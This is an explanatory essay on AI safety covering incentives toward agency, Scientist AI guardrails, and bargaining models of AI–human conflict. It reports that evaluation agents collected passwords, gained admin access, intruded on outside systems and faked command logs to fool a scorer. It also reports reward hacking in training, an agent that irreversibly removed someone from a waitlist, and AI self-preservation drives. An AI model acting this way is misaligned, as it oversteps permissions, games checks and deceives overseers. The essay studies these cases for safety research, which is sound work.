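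The agents pursued several small-scale instrumental goals. To pass a test, they collected passwords, obtained administrator access and used someone else's computer. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, agents faked records of commands, apparently as small trials of a way to mislead the scorer. They showed little sign of trying to deceive human reviewers.

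OpenAI's review of the earlier training gives the best available evidence that rewards contributed to the incident. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that similar cheating increased over the training runs behind the incident, and that in one of those runs, agents also increasingly probed systems outside their task. Training had reinforced both behaviours when they led to success.

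The test was an evaluation, so passing it wouldn't have changed the networks' parameters. The agents pursued a high score anyway, which suggests that earlier training had left them disposed to seek one. They may not have simply maximised their own individual scores, since some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs but give the others useful information. However, many of these volunteers had little of their allowance left or thought the scorer would reject them anyway. OpenAI suggests that the agents had learned to cooperate through an official tool during training, and that this cooperation generalised to unofficial channels.

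The agents' behavior also depended heavily on their circumstances. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and agents were more likely to join when they had longer to work. In early follow-up experiments, using the system prompt and software from OpenAI's coding product reduced attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. A conditioned predictor might respond this way because the new prompt describes a better-behaved assistant, while an agent might do so because it cares about following clear instructions.

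Reinforcing successful cheating probably made the attack more likely, but the evidence does not establish this. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. Its team spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the transcripts. OpenAI's account of the training describes trends in its own runs and includes no comparison run in which cheating earned no reward.

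### Failures without a consistent aim

Many failures of AI agents look nothing like the pursuit of a goal. A coding agent may delete a file it needs, misread an error message and give a different wrong answer on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is inconsistent in this way. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

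error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average result, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. A model's error is all bias if it always chooses the same wrong answer, and all variance if its answers vary but are right on average. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per task. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but the pattern also appeared when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the longer and shorter attempts were similarly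 accurate.

Larger models weren't always more coherent. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also used next-token prediction to train small networks to imitate a program that takes steps towards a mathematical optimum. As the networks grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to follow a steady path to it.

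These results are evidence against the assumption that a more capable model will automatically pursue its aims more consistently. Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may often resemble industrial accidents. If so, a model that acquired a bad goal might also fail to keep pursuing it throughout a long task. Averaging several answers reduces the inconsistency, but an agent usually can't average its actions in the world because it can't undo them and try again.

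The measure does not show whether a single attempt has a consistent aim. Suppose a model passes a software test in 99 of 100 attempts. The bias is 0.01, so bias² is 0.0001. The variance is 0.0099, so 99% of the error counts as incoherent. The figure would be the same whether the one failure was a careless slip or a determined attempt to sabotage the test. A rare failure always looks incoherent across attempts, even if the model spent hours pursuing one goal in the attempt that failed.

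Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks whose scores they thought matched what people wanted. They expect consistent errors to account for most of the error as models improve if the training objective is badly specified, because a capable model will reliably do what the objective rewards. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents in separate runs worked towards the same unintended result for more than a day, after training that had sometimes rewarded cheating.

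## Designs that keep prediction apart from agency

If training on results teaches models to pursue results, developers could try to get useful work from systems that are never trained that way. Someone or something still has to act on these systems' predictions, and the proposals differ mainly in how they handle that step.

### Tools and oracles

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in the early 2010s that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive. Karnofsky called the first kind of system a tool and saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its users. Bostrom discussed a similar idea, the oracle, which only answers questions. He thought people could confine an oracle fairly easily and check some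 of its answers with little effort, but he worried that it might steer its users towards easy questions or make the world easier to predict.

Gwern Branwen objects in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users and competition will favour agents. People would rather be taken to their destination than given directions. Relying on a person to carry out the advice also slows the work down. If a human trader's approval takes up half the time of each trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the rate of trading. In chess contests where each team combined humans and programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 the humans' mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided the games. Users also tend to stop checking suggestions after approving hundreds of good ones, so keeping a human in charge may provide little safety.

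Branwen also argues that agents will be better than tools even at prediction, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to spend on each question. Because an agent can decline to act, the best possible agent should do at least as well as the best possible tool.

This argument groups very different kinds of choice. The prediction loss already rewards a network for directing its attention well. It doesn't reward running experiments, but separate software can run them and give the predictor the results. The comparison also concerns the best possible agent, which may be quite unlike the agents that training produces. The economic argument seems stronger, since the leading developers now train their models to act. A design without agency has to be useful enough that people choose it anyway.

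### Choosing what a predictor predicts

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues try to get that usefulness from prediction. A model that can predict any document can predict excellent ones, so developers could describe a situation in which skilled people would have produced the work they want, then have the model predict that work. They can condition the model this way with a prompt or by fine-tuning.

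When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists, which is probably what a document with that title would have contained. When they changed the prompt to present the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote a report that supposedly contained a full solution. GPT-3.5 presumably had no solution, but the new wording led it to predict a more ambitious document.

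A developer can condition a model only on observations. For example, they can condition it on documents in which trustworthy people call a solution correct, but not on the solution being correct. Someone could have forged those documents or deceived the people who wrote them, and a good predictor assigns some probability to each possibility.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

An exceptionally strong game of chess from 1990 almost certainly came from two excellent human players, but one from 2022 almost certainly came from a program. Similarly, the better the research a developer asks a model for, the more likely it is that an AI wrote it. A version of GPT-3.5 made this kind of inference when it wrote an article on the future of AI and then attributed it to "an AI writer".

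This becomes dangerous if the predicted AI would use its writing to manipulate people. An accurate prediction of its research would include the manipulation, as far as the predictor could reproduce it. This could happen even if the predictor had no bad goals of its own and no superhuman intelligence. A human researcher would also be a bad source of advice if she did her best to write what a malicious superintelligence would write.

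Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a capable, deceptive AI already existing, and that such an AI would certainly publish an apparent solution to the alignment problem within a year. Suppose also that, without such an AI, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that people would publish one in that time. If the developer conditions the model on a solution appearing, the odds are about ten to one that the AI wrote it. If the developer instead conditions on a modest result that people would produce half the time, the chance that the AI wrote it is about 1 in 500.

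Hubinger and colleagues point out that predicting future research is safe only if dangerous AIs are unlikely to exist in that future. The method therefore reduces overall risk only if developers can get the model to predict humans even when dangerous AIs are likely.

One way to try to keep a model from predicting the output of an advanced AI is to describe a world in which AI development has stalled, for instance because a disaster destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. But a sufficiently capable AI that already existed could have faked the news of the disaster, so no description can reduce the chance of predicting such an AI below the model's estimate of the chance that one exists today. An unlikely description increases the chance of predicting one, just as an unlikely request does.

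Training only on older text would reduce that estimate, because dangerous AIs were less likely to exist in the past, but it would discard much useful data. Developers could also remove all AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model would learn never to predict it. A few missed documents could undo this, and an AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted. Some developers are also adding AI-written text rather than removing it, such as the synthetic text in K2-Horizon's pretraining data.

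Another approach is to split a large project into many small requests, each of which people could plausibly have fulfilled. The developer can't simply feed one result into the next request, because a year's research that appears overnight looks even more like the work of an AI. The risk also accumulates across separate requests. If each has an independent 1 in 500 chance of producing a prediction of the deceptive AI, 500 requests have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

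The simplest remedy is for developers to limit what they ask of the model. They could make their requests gradually more ambitious and stop when the answers stop improving, since asking for more than the model can do adds risk without benefit. Even this works only for things that some conceivable group of humans could have done. In January 2023, Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless considered conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models. Their argument assumes that the network really is a predictor and not, for example, a deceptively aligned agent imitating one.

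### From what people say to what is true

The Scientist AI proposed by Bengio and colleagues avoids part of this problem by changing what the predictor estimates. A language model estimates which text comes next, so it has to infer who is writing. The Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, instead estimates the probability that a given statement is true. In LawZero's example, someone enters the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the Predictor returns 0.05.

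The design starts by rewriting the training data, a step called contextualization. Software records direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements as facts, and nearly everything else as something that a particular source said at a particular time. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The dataset records as a fact that the company said so, but leaves open whether the product is safe.

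Suppose 70% of products of this kind are safe, and companies call their products safe 99% of the time when they are and 90% of the time when they aren't. A language model that predicts a company's announcement should give "safe" a probability of about 96%. The Predictor should treat an announcement of "safe" only as evidence, and estimate a 72% chance that the product is safe. It likewise treats a blackmailer's letter as a record of what the blackmailer wrote, so it can learn about blackmail without learning to continue the letter.

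The dataset rarely states directly whether a claim is true, so the Predictor has to learn this from how well the claim explains the records. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. For the company's announcement, it must propose that the product is safe, and it might add that the company faces a lawsuit. The Predictor estimates how probable these statements are, and training adjusts its estimates to fit the data better. The statement that the product is safe also has to fit injury reports, a rival's tests and any later recall. Bengio and colleagues expect that facts about the world will usually be the most compact explanation of so many records.

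That expectation is an assumption, and Bengio and colleagues say it needs testing. The Predictor might instead learn to treat "X is true" as meaning roughly "well-informed people would say X". The two readings agree on most of the data but differ wherever well-informed people are wrong, which is where an independent judgement would be most valuable. They suggest comparing the Predictor's answers to pairs of questions, one about a claim and one about someone making it. They also argue that a hidden second meaning would make the explanations longer and less consistent, so training should discourage it.

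The training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities a perfect reasoner with given starting beliefs would reach after seeing the whole dataset. Bengio and colleagues call an answer that matches this target honest because it depends only on the starting beliefs and the evidence. It can still be wrong if the data are misleading or incomplete.

### Training without feedback from deployment

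Consequence-invariant training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects of its answers, whether developers observe those effects or only predict them. This also applies when developers choose which saved version of the network to keep. The predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, because training scores those forecasts for accuracy like any others.

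Bengio and colleagues give a formal version based on relabelling the future. A permitted relabelling leaves the past as it was and keeps every probability in the starting point, called the prior, the same. Swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin is an example. Write Q for a predictor, Q′ for the predictor after one training update, and σQ for a predictor that answers every question as Q would answer the relabelled version. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every permitted relabelling σ,

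probability of an update from σQ to σQ′ = probability of an update from Q to Q′

If training favoured predictors whose answers made future coins land heads, swapping the labels would make it favour tails, and the two probabilities would differ.

In one example, a counter moves up or down one step at a time. The chance of an upward step equals the probability the predictor publishes, as long as that probability is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could use its forecasts to steer the counter. It could steer towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above. Swapping up and down is a permitted relabelling, and a predictor that is unaffected by the swap must give opposite forecasts at opposite positions. If it forecasts 75% at −5, it must forecast 25% at +5. The steering predictor breaks this symmetry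 because it forecasts 75% at both positions.

Symmetry between up and down does not rule out a predictor that steers the counter towards zero, because such a predictor already treats up and down alike. The protection therefore depends on a relabelling that exchanges the outcome in question for a different one. Bengio and colleagues argue that many relabellings exist, since future random events can be swapped in many ways, but they have not analysed how many the Predictor's questions can express. It is hard to state one that exchanges a world in which people lose control of AI for an equally probable world in which they keep it.

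The formal requirement applies to the training process, because an imperfect predictor will almost certainly violate the symmetry somewhere. The requirement is also hard to check by observing a system's behaviour. A company could meet it in every training run and still select predictors for their consequences over several years, if it kept reusing the training recipe whose predictor had the most profitable effects.

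*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a related property called consequence-blindness. A consequence-blind predictor ignores its own influence when judging how likely a prediction is to come true. This property is hard to define because a prediction can affect the world through other AIs that anticipate it, as well as through the people who read it. The Scientist AI design doesn't need a complete list of these channels, because it restricts what training can reward. But that restriction doesn't determine how the Predictor will handle cases where its own answers influence the future, so the design also trains it on those cases directly.

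### Published answers as interventions

When a respected forecaster announces that a bank will probably fail, the announcement is evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If the Scientist AI's software simply sets its own published figure to 90%, that figure is not evidence about the bank's accounts, though it may still frighten depositors. The design treats every published answer like the second case, as an intervention. The notation do(published answer = 90%) means that something outside the situation set the figure, so the Predictor may revise its estimates of what will happen but not of what has already happened.

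This lets the surrounding software test each possible figure before publishing one, by using the Predictor to forecast what would happen if that figure were published. For the bank whose depositors panic when the published figure is 80% or more, the software should find the two fixed points described earlier, 50% and 99%.

If more than one figure matches its own effect, a written rule that people can inspect decides between them, for example by choosing the less harmful one, which here is 50%. If no figure matches, the software can choose the one that comes closest. When training uses predictions about the effects of a published answer, it blocks any signal that would pass back through that answer and change the Predictor. The Predictor can therefore learn that an announcement would cause a panic without being rewarded for causing one. Records of what happened can be used to train a later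 predictor, but not the one whose answers people are using.

### Withholding risky answers

The Predictor also acts as a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the software uses the Predictor to estimate the probability p of a specified harm, both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The software withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, log [p / (1 − p)], by at least a set amount.

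LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software returns "noprediction". If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by 3.75.

When risks are small, log-odds measure relative changes, so a threshold based on them can block a tiny absolute increase in risk and allow a much larger one. With a threshold of 0.5, the software would withhold an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the log-odds would rise by 0.69. It would release an answer that raised the chance from 50% to 60%, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.41. Designers may therefore want a separate limit on the absolute increase in risk.

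Many small increases can also add up to a large one. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05, and the increases added together, the chance of harm would rise from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the increase over the whole period of use. To argue that the system is safe, they have to assume that even an ideal predictor, used with the guardrail, would stay within this limit. They also treat withholding an answer as the safe option, which would often be wrong in a medical emergency.

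Designers of a guardrail have to decide what counts as harm. Lu and Bengio describe a case, first reported by ABC News, in which an Australian asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent removed the person at the front of the list. The user told the agent to reverse this, but it couldn't. A guardrail designed to prevent only toxins and cyberattacks would not have stopped the agent.

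### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, even if the objective never rewards danger. The main theorem in Bengio and colleagues' paper bounds the probability of this. It defines a predictor as dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than the limit for the whole period of use. The theorem measures this increase with the ideal predictor's probabilities, so it doesn't cover risks that the available data don't reveal.

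The theorem sorts predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, so that each band contains predictors that are about equally far from the training target. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band of the randomly initialised networks from which training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one predictor in a billion in each band is dangerous at the start, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

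In each band, the dangerous fraction starts at R_shell at most, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. It therefore never exceeds C_bad × R_shell in any band, so the average over all the bands doesn't either.

The bound gives no information if the product is 1 or more, since no probability can exceed 1. The product is 1 if one predictor in a thousand is dangerous at the start and training makes dangerous ones a thousand times more common, or even if only one in a billion is dangerous but training makes them a billion times more common. So the theorem is reassuring only if there are good reasons to think the product is small.

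### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. They imagine using the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm its users. To harm 100 people, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

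They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. In a real network, mistakes are likely to have common causes, because the same parameters produce every answer. A network that consistently underestimated the danger of gentle, flattering manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one flaw. If one network in a thousand had the flaw, R_shell would be at least 0.001, and a thousandfold increase during training would be enough to make the bound useless. A hidden goal would be another common cause.

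The paper gives a more careful argument based on geometry. Suppose a predictor can deviate from the ideal in d independent directions, m of which matter for the harm. If deviations are equally likely to point in any direction, the harmful directions account for an average share of m/d of the total squared deviation. With m = 100 and d = 1,000,000, that average is 0.01%. By the paper's formula, the chance that the share reaches 1% is less than 1 in 10⁷⁸⁰⁰.

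Deviations in a real network are probably not spread so evenly. Bengio and colleagues note that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful deviations barely affected the loss. This could be true of a mistake that appears only in rare situations, or of a hidden subagent that always approves the correct prediction during training. The design therefore requires training to give substantial weight to questions about safety, so that such deviations noticeably increase the loss.

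The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariant training. Training makes accurate networks vastly more common than they are among random networks, but comparing only networks with similar losses removes most of that effect. Among those networks, training might still find the dangerous ones more easily than the safe ones. Bengio and colleagues argue that this could happen only through an accidental correlation, because nothing in the training signal refers to the harm. They may be right, but their argument depends on the same poorly understood inductive biases as the debate about deceptive alignment.

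Measuring either number would be very hard. Almost no randomly initialised network predicts well, so we would learn very little about the low-loss bands that matter most by sampling random networks. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could still be false if the search found none. Researchers could also check whether the information that guides training, such as the gradients, helps to identify predictors with some measurable stand-in for danger, in which case C_bad could be large.

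The theorem covers every step of training, including the intermediate stages at which a predictor might be dangerous. The paper also offers a weaker result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. With enough computation, the Predictor should approach the ideal one and become as safe as the ideal one would be. But every real predictor will fall short of the ideal, and this result doesn't guarantee the safety of one that does.

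### From the proposal to a working system

The paper lists requirements for the software that rewrites the data but doesn't give a finished algorithm. Even a good algorithm would make mistakes. If it wrongly labeled one claim in 10,000 as a fact, a dataset of 10 billion claims would contain a million such errors, though some of the mislabeled claims would still be true. Bengio and colleagues recommend checking the data for suspicious records and withholding answers when uncertainty is high.

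The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It argues that a Predictor could in principle retain everything a language model needs to predict text, but it doesn't claim that a Predictor would be as capable in practice with the same resources. The full design would not start from an existing language model. A first test that needs fewer resources would be to fine-tune an existing model on contextualized data with the new objective, then measure whether it became more accurate and less likely to imitate people's goals.

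Some of the Predictor's internal information may also be impossible to express as a statement. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a network to report what it represents internally and not just what a person would say. The Explainer helps by requiring the system to put its reasoning into sentences, to which the Predictor must assign consistent probabilities. But a process hidden in the network could produce reasonable explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a process would have to make coordinated mistakes, which their theorem covers. The strength of this reply depends on how well they can show that C_bad and R_shell are small.

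The guarantee doesn't extend to agents that use the Predictor, which is a serious limitation if Branwen is right about what people will want. The Predictor only evaluates statements, so something else has to propose a drug, proof or plan. Lu and Bengio describe an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness, and other software decides whether to install it. The developer could use an untrusted model to write the patch, since the design relies on the Predictor to catch dangerous proposals.

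Each new plan an agent proposes gives the guardrail another chance to fail. If the Predictor mistakenly approves one dangerous plan in 1,000, and the mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 such plans has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An agent that learned from each refusal could have a higher chance. The theorem doesn't cover deliberate attempts to find questions that the Predictor gets wrong, or several Predictors working together.

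Bengio and colleagues allow separate software to search databases and run programs for the Predictor, as long as the results serve only as evidence and training rewards only greater accuracy. If developers trained the Predictor itself on the results of its interactions with the world, the safety argument would no longer apply. Lu and Bengio recommend using independent checks, narrow permissions and monitoring that the agent can't detect or alter. These controls take time and money, so the commercial pressure to build agents is also likely to lead to weaker controls.

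## Whether training on human text makes conflict more or less likely

Developers will probably keep building agents because of commercial pressure, and for now they build them from networks first trained to predict human text. Some researchers think this training makes a serious conflict with people less likely, because the agents reason and behave somewhat as people do. Others think this resemblance makes conflict more likely. Still others think it is superficial or won't last.

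### What a serious conflict requires

AI systems and humanity would fight a war only if their goals were opposed, the AI systems had enough power to pursue their goals by force, and the two sides failed to reach a settlement. Most conflicts of interest never become violent, because fighting destroys some of what the sides are fighting over.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2026) uses political scientist James Fearon's 1995 bargaining model to examine why AI and humanity might fail to settle. Suppose the two sides are dividing control of the world's computing power, and the winner of a war would take all of it. The AI side would win with probability 0.5, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the stakes by fighting, whoever won. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, so any split that gives the AI side between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war.

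If the two sides disagree about who would win, there may be no deal that both would accept. Suppose the AI side believes its chance of winning is 0.7, while humans believe it is 0.4, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The AI side demands at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Humans put their own chance at 0.6 and want at least 0.5 for themselves, so they offer at most 0.5, and no split satisfies both. In general, a deal exists only if the AI side's estimate of its chance exceeds the humans' estimate of that chance by no more than the two sides' combined losses from war. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the combined losses are only 0.2.

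Goldstein assumes that the AI systems have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He supports the first assumption by citing the difficulty of specifying rewards and instrumental convergence. A system with no goals about the world would have nothing to bargain for. It would not be a party to the conflict, though people could still use it as a weapon against each other.

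The goal can come from a prompt or a character rather than the network itself, and it matters as long as it lasts. Goldstein's analysis covers a single system, a swarm of copies or a company of different AIs, provided they can act together. They don't need a government to do so. The hundreds of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face coordinated through a message board.

The assumption about power matters because much weaker AI systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would have little reason to bargain. Goldstein compares the second case to people stepping on anthills. Even a settlement might be bad for humans. If the AI side had a 95% chance of winning, it would expect to get 85% of the stakes from war and humans would expect nothing, so a peaceful deal could leave humans with at most 15% and possibly nothing.

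### Why the two sides might fail to settle

Goldstein expects unusually large disagreements about who would win a war between humans and AI. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice benchmark into a chance of victory, and there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons might do nothing to software, and fighting might take place largely over information and networks. The two sides may analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may assume they can't lose. Without such differences, both sides could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds.

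Humans and AIs could also fail to settle even if they agreed about the odds of winning a war, because a side that becomes more powerful may not keep to an earlier deal. Suppose the two sides have one unit of resources to divide in each of the next ten years, and the winner of a war this year would take all ten units. If each side has an even chance of winning and would lose a tenth of the total by fighting, war now is worth 4 units to each. From next year, the AI side would have a 0.9 probability of winning. After losing a tenth of the remaining resources, it could expect to get 0.8 of them from war, so it would leave humans at most 0.2 units a year. Even if the AI side gave up all of this year's unit, humans would get at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 units from peace, so they would do better by fighting now.

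Both sides would prefer to share everything equally for ten years, which would give each 5 units, but the AI side cannot guarantee that it will keep to this once it is stronger. Goldstein thinks AI makes such problems severe because capabilities grow with computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AI systems may help to improve themselves. He cites Fearon's argument that bargaining can often cope with gradual changes in power, which suggests the jumps are the most dangerous. Some compromises would themselves change the balance of power. For example, an AI system that accepts an off-switch is weaker in every later negotiation.

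If war breaks out, the two sides still have to agree on limits, such as sparing cities. In Goldstein's simple game, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Let q be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is worth 0.4q, and fighting without limits is worth 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is above one half.

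Human armies often form such expectations without a formal agreement by relying on what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. These are options that stand out to everyone, such as stopping at a river or not using poison gas. Similarly, when people try to choose the same positive number without communicating, they tend to choose 1.

### What shared reasoning and conventions can do

Training on human text could help with some of these problems. A model trained on the same history books that a general has read may reach a similar estimate of who would win. It has also been trained on text about the Geneva Conventions and can identify which boundaries people treat as obvious. Goldstein recommends designing AI systems that analyse data as people do and resemble us in structure, and a text-trained model seems to fit this recommendation better than a system that learned strategy by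 playing against itself.

Two sides that reason similarly can still disagree, because people commonly overrate their own side. If the true odds are even and each side overrates its own chance of winning by 0.15, the AI side puts its chance at 0.65, while humans put the AI side's chance at 0.35. The gap is again 0.3, too large for a deal in the first example. A model that faithfully imitates human judgement might share this bias, and human text also contains plenty of advice on bluffing.

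An AI system could also learn a convention from human text without having a reason to keep it. Human armies have often spared civilians partly because they had civilians of their own to protect. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory, so humans would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Training on more human text would not change that. Goldstein's proposed remedies include giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, and publishing a list that matches each human city with a computing cluster.

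Shared conventions could even strengthen the AI side. Goldstein repeats Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who can hold off a mob of twenty only if the mob fails to coordinate. He therefore suggests building AI systems with varied designs and ways of thinking. But models from different developers learn from much of the same text, so they may pick the same obvious plans and meeting places without discussing them.

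Training on human text does least to reduce the risk of conflict caused by changes in power. A model can fully understand why a promise matters and still be unable to prove that it will keep the promise once it is ten times more capable.

### Goals that resemble human ones

With the law professor Peter Salib, Goldstein has also made a more hopeful argument about whether the two sides' goals would conflict at all. In AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), they examine the older case for expecting disaster, which treats an AI's ultimate goal as a random draw from all possible goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips can never be certain it counted correctly, so it converts the solar system into equipment for checking.

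Salib and Goldstein argue that language models have become excellent at reasoning without becoming maximisers. If a system gets its intelligence mainly by imitating people, its goals should roughly resemble theirs, and in conversation these models do seem to have vaguely human goals. A person told to fetch paperclips stops when there are enough, and a model that has learned from people will usually stop too.

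Salib argues that an AI may not want to build a more powerful successor, because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. If that is right, power might shift more slowly than the self-improvement argument suggests. But human developers decide whether to build the next model, and they can ask the current one to help.

Salib and Goldstein themselves give the best reply to the argument from imitation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is closer than imitating human text is to how AlphaZero learned strange chess strategies by playing against itself, so it may move models back towards the behaviour the older arguments predicted. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn how a test was scored showed some of the single-mindedness of the hypothetical AI that turns the solar system into paperclips, though their actions were far less extreme.

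A system that resembles a person could still be a dangerous rival. Humans compete for scarce resources, which leads to conflicts ranging from theft to world wars. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving sufficiently capable AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and bring some lawsuits, so that humans and AI systems both gain more from trade than from violence. These rights could make promises more credible, but only while courts can enforce a judgment against either side.

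### Goals written in plain language

In a 2023 essay, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language models also make it easier to give an agent the right goal. They discuss language agents, which combine a model with files that record the agent's beliefs, goals and plans in ordinary sentences. Park and colleagues placed such agents in a simulated town. One agent, Sam Moore, began a day with the goal of running for local office and spent it persuading the other residents to vote for him.

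The alternative is to train a goal into a network with rewards, which can go wrong in odd ways. Researchers once tried to teach a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the brick over. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that people can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and that its model would interpret this as ruling out flipping the brick. Similarly, an agent that understands what keys are for has no reason to collect more keys than there are boxes to open.

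People can also read the agent's files to learn what it is planning. In the bargaining model, this would make bluffing and mistaken estimates less likely, and it would let people stop a dangerous plan early.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini estimate how much this reduces the risk that humans permanently lose control of advanced AI. They begin with four probabilities from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith:

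0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.10

The first is the probability that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones of similar ability. The others, each assuming the earlier steps, are the probabilities that some systems will seek power, that this will permanently disempower humanity, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. Language agents, they argue, lower the first and third probabilities very substantially and the second moderately. Dividing the first and third by ten and halving the second reduces the risk to about 0.05%. Halving the first and third and cutting the second by a quarter reduces it to about 1.9%. The results differ by a factor of nearly 40, depending only on what "very substantially" and "moderately" mean, so the calculation illustrates their view more than it supports it.

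Their argument also depends on how developers built agents in 2023. To the worry that the underlying model might have its own goal and slip it into the agent's plans, they answer that the model doesn't know its outputs drive an agent, so it would have no incentive to mislead anyone. Developers now train models on records of agents at work and reward the models for finishing tasks, so a current model can learn what its outputs do.

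Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that agents trained by reinforcement learning might perform better, which would give developers a reason to invest in them. In practice, developers have combined reinforcement learning with language agents. An agent may still keep its plan in a text file, but rewards have shaped how the network interprets the plan and what it does when the plan fails. An agent's written reasons can also be a poor guide to its behaviour, as they were with Mythos 5.

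### Human drives in human text

People write about wanting to live, defeating rivals and deceiving enemies. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a network trained to imitate human writing will also imitate human drives, including self-preservation. They expect training on human approval to make this worse, and they cite warnings, including Russell's, that AI with human-like drives and superhuman abilities could be dangerous.

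A drive learned by imitation doesn't need to serve any further goal. The instrumental argument implies that an agent whose work ends tomorrow has no reason to care whether it exists next year. An imitation of a person might care anyway, because people do. So training on human text could give a drive for self-preservation to a system that has no long-term plans.

It is less clear that this drive would lead to war. In the original example, the AI side would accept any split above 0.4. If it dreaded losing its hardware, so that it valued its losses from war at 0.3 instead of 0.1, it would accept anything above 0.2, and a settlement would be easier to find. But the drive would make a dispute about the off-switch much harder to settle, because there is no obvious compromise between being switched on and being switched off.

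Some other human motives make settlement harder. In the ultimatum game, people often turn down money because they find the offer insulting. Suppose each side would rather fight than accept less than 55% of the stakes, because anything lower feels unfair. No split can satisfy both, even though they agree about the odds and would be better off taking half each than fighting. Purely calculating agents would take the half. Goldstein assumes that both sides are rational, so the model leaves out this way that human-like AI could make war more likely.

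The best reply is that human text contains at least as much cooperation as rivalry. People also write about keeping promises, forgiving debts and compromising with neighbours they dislike, and most people settle most disputes peacefully. Developers can choose which of these patterns to strengthen, for example by adding documents about well-behaved AI to the training data, as Tice and colleagues did.

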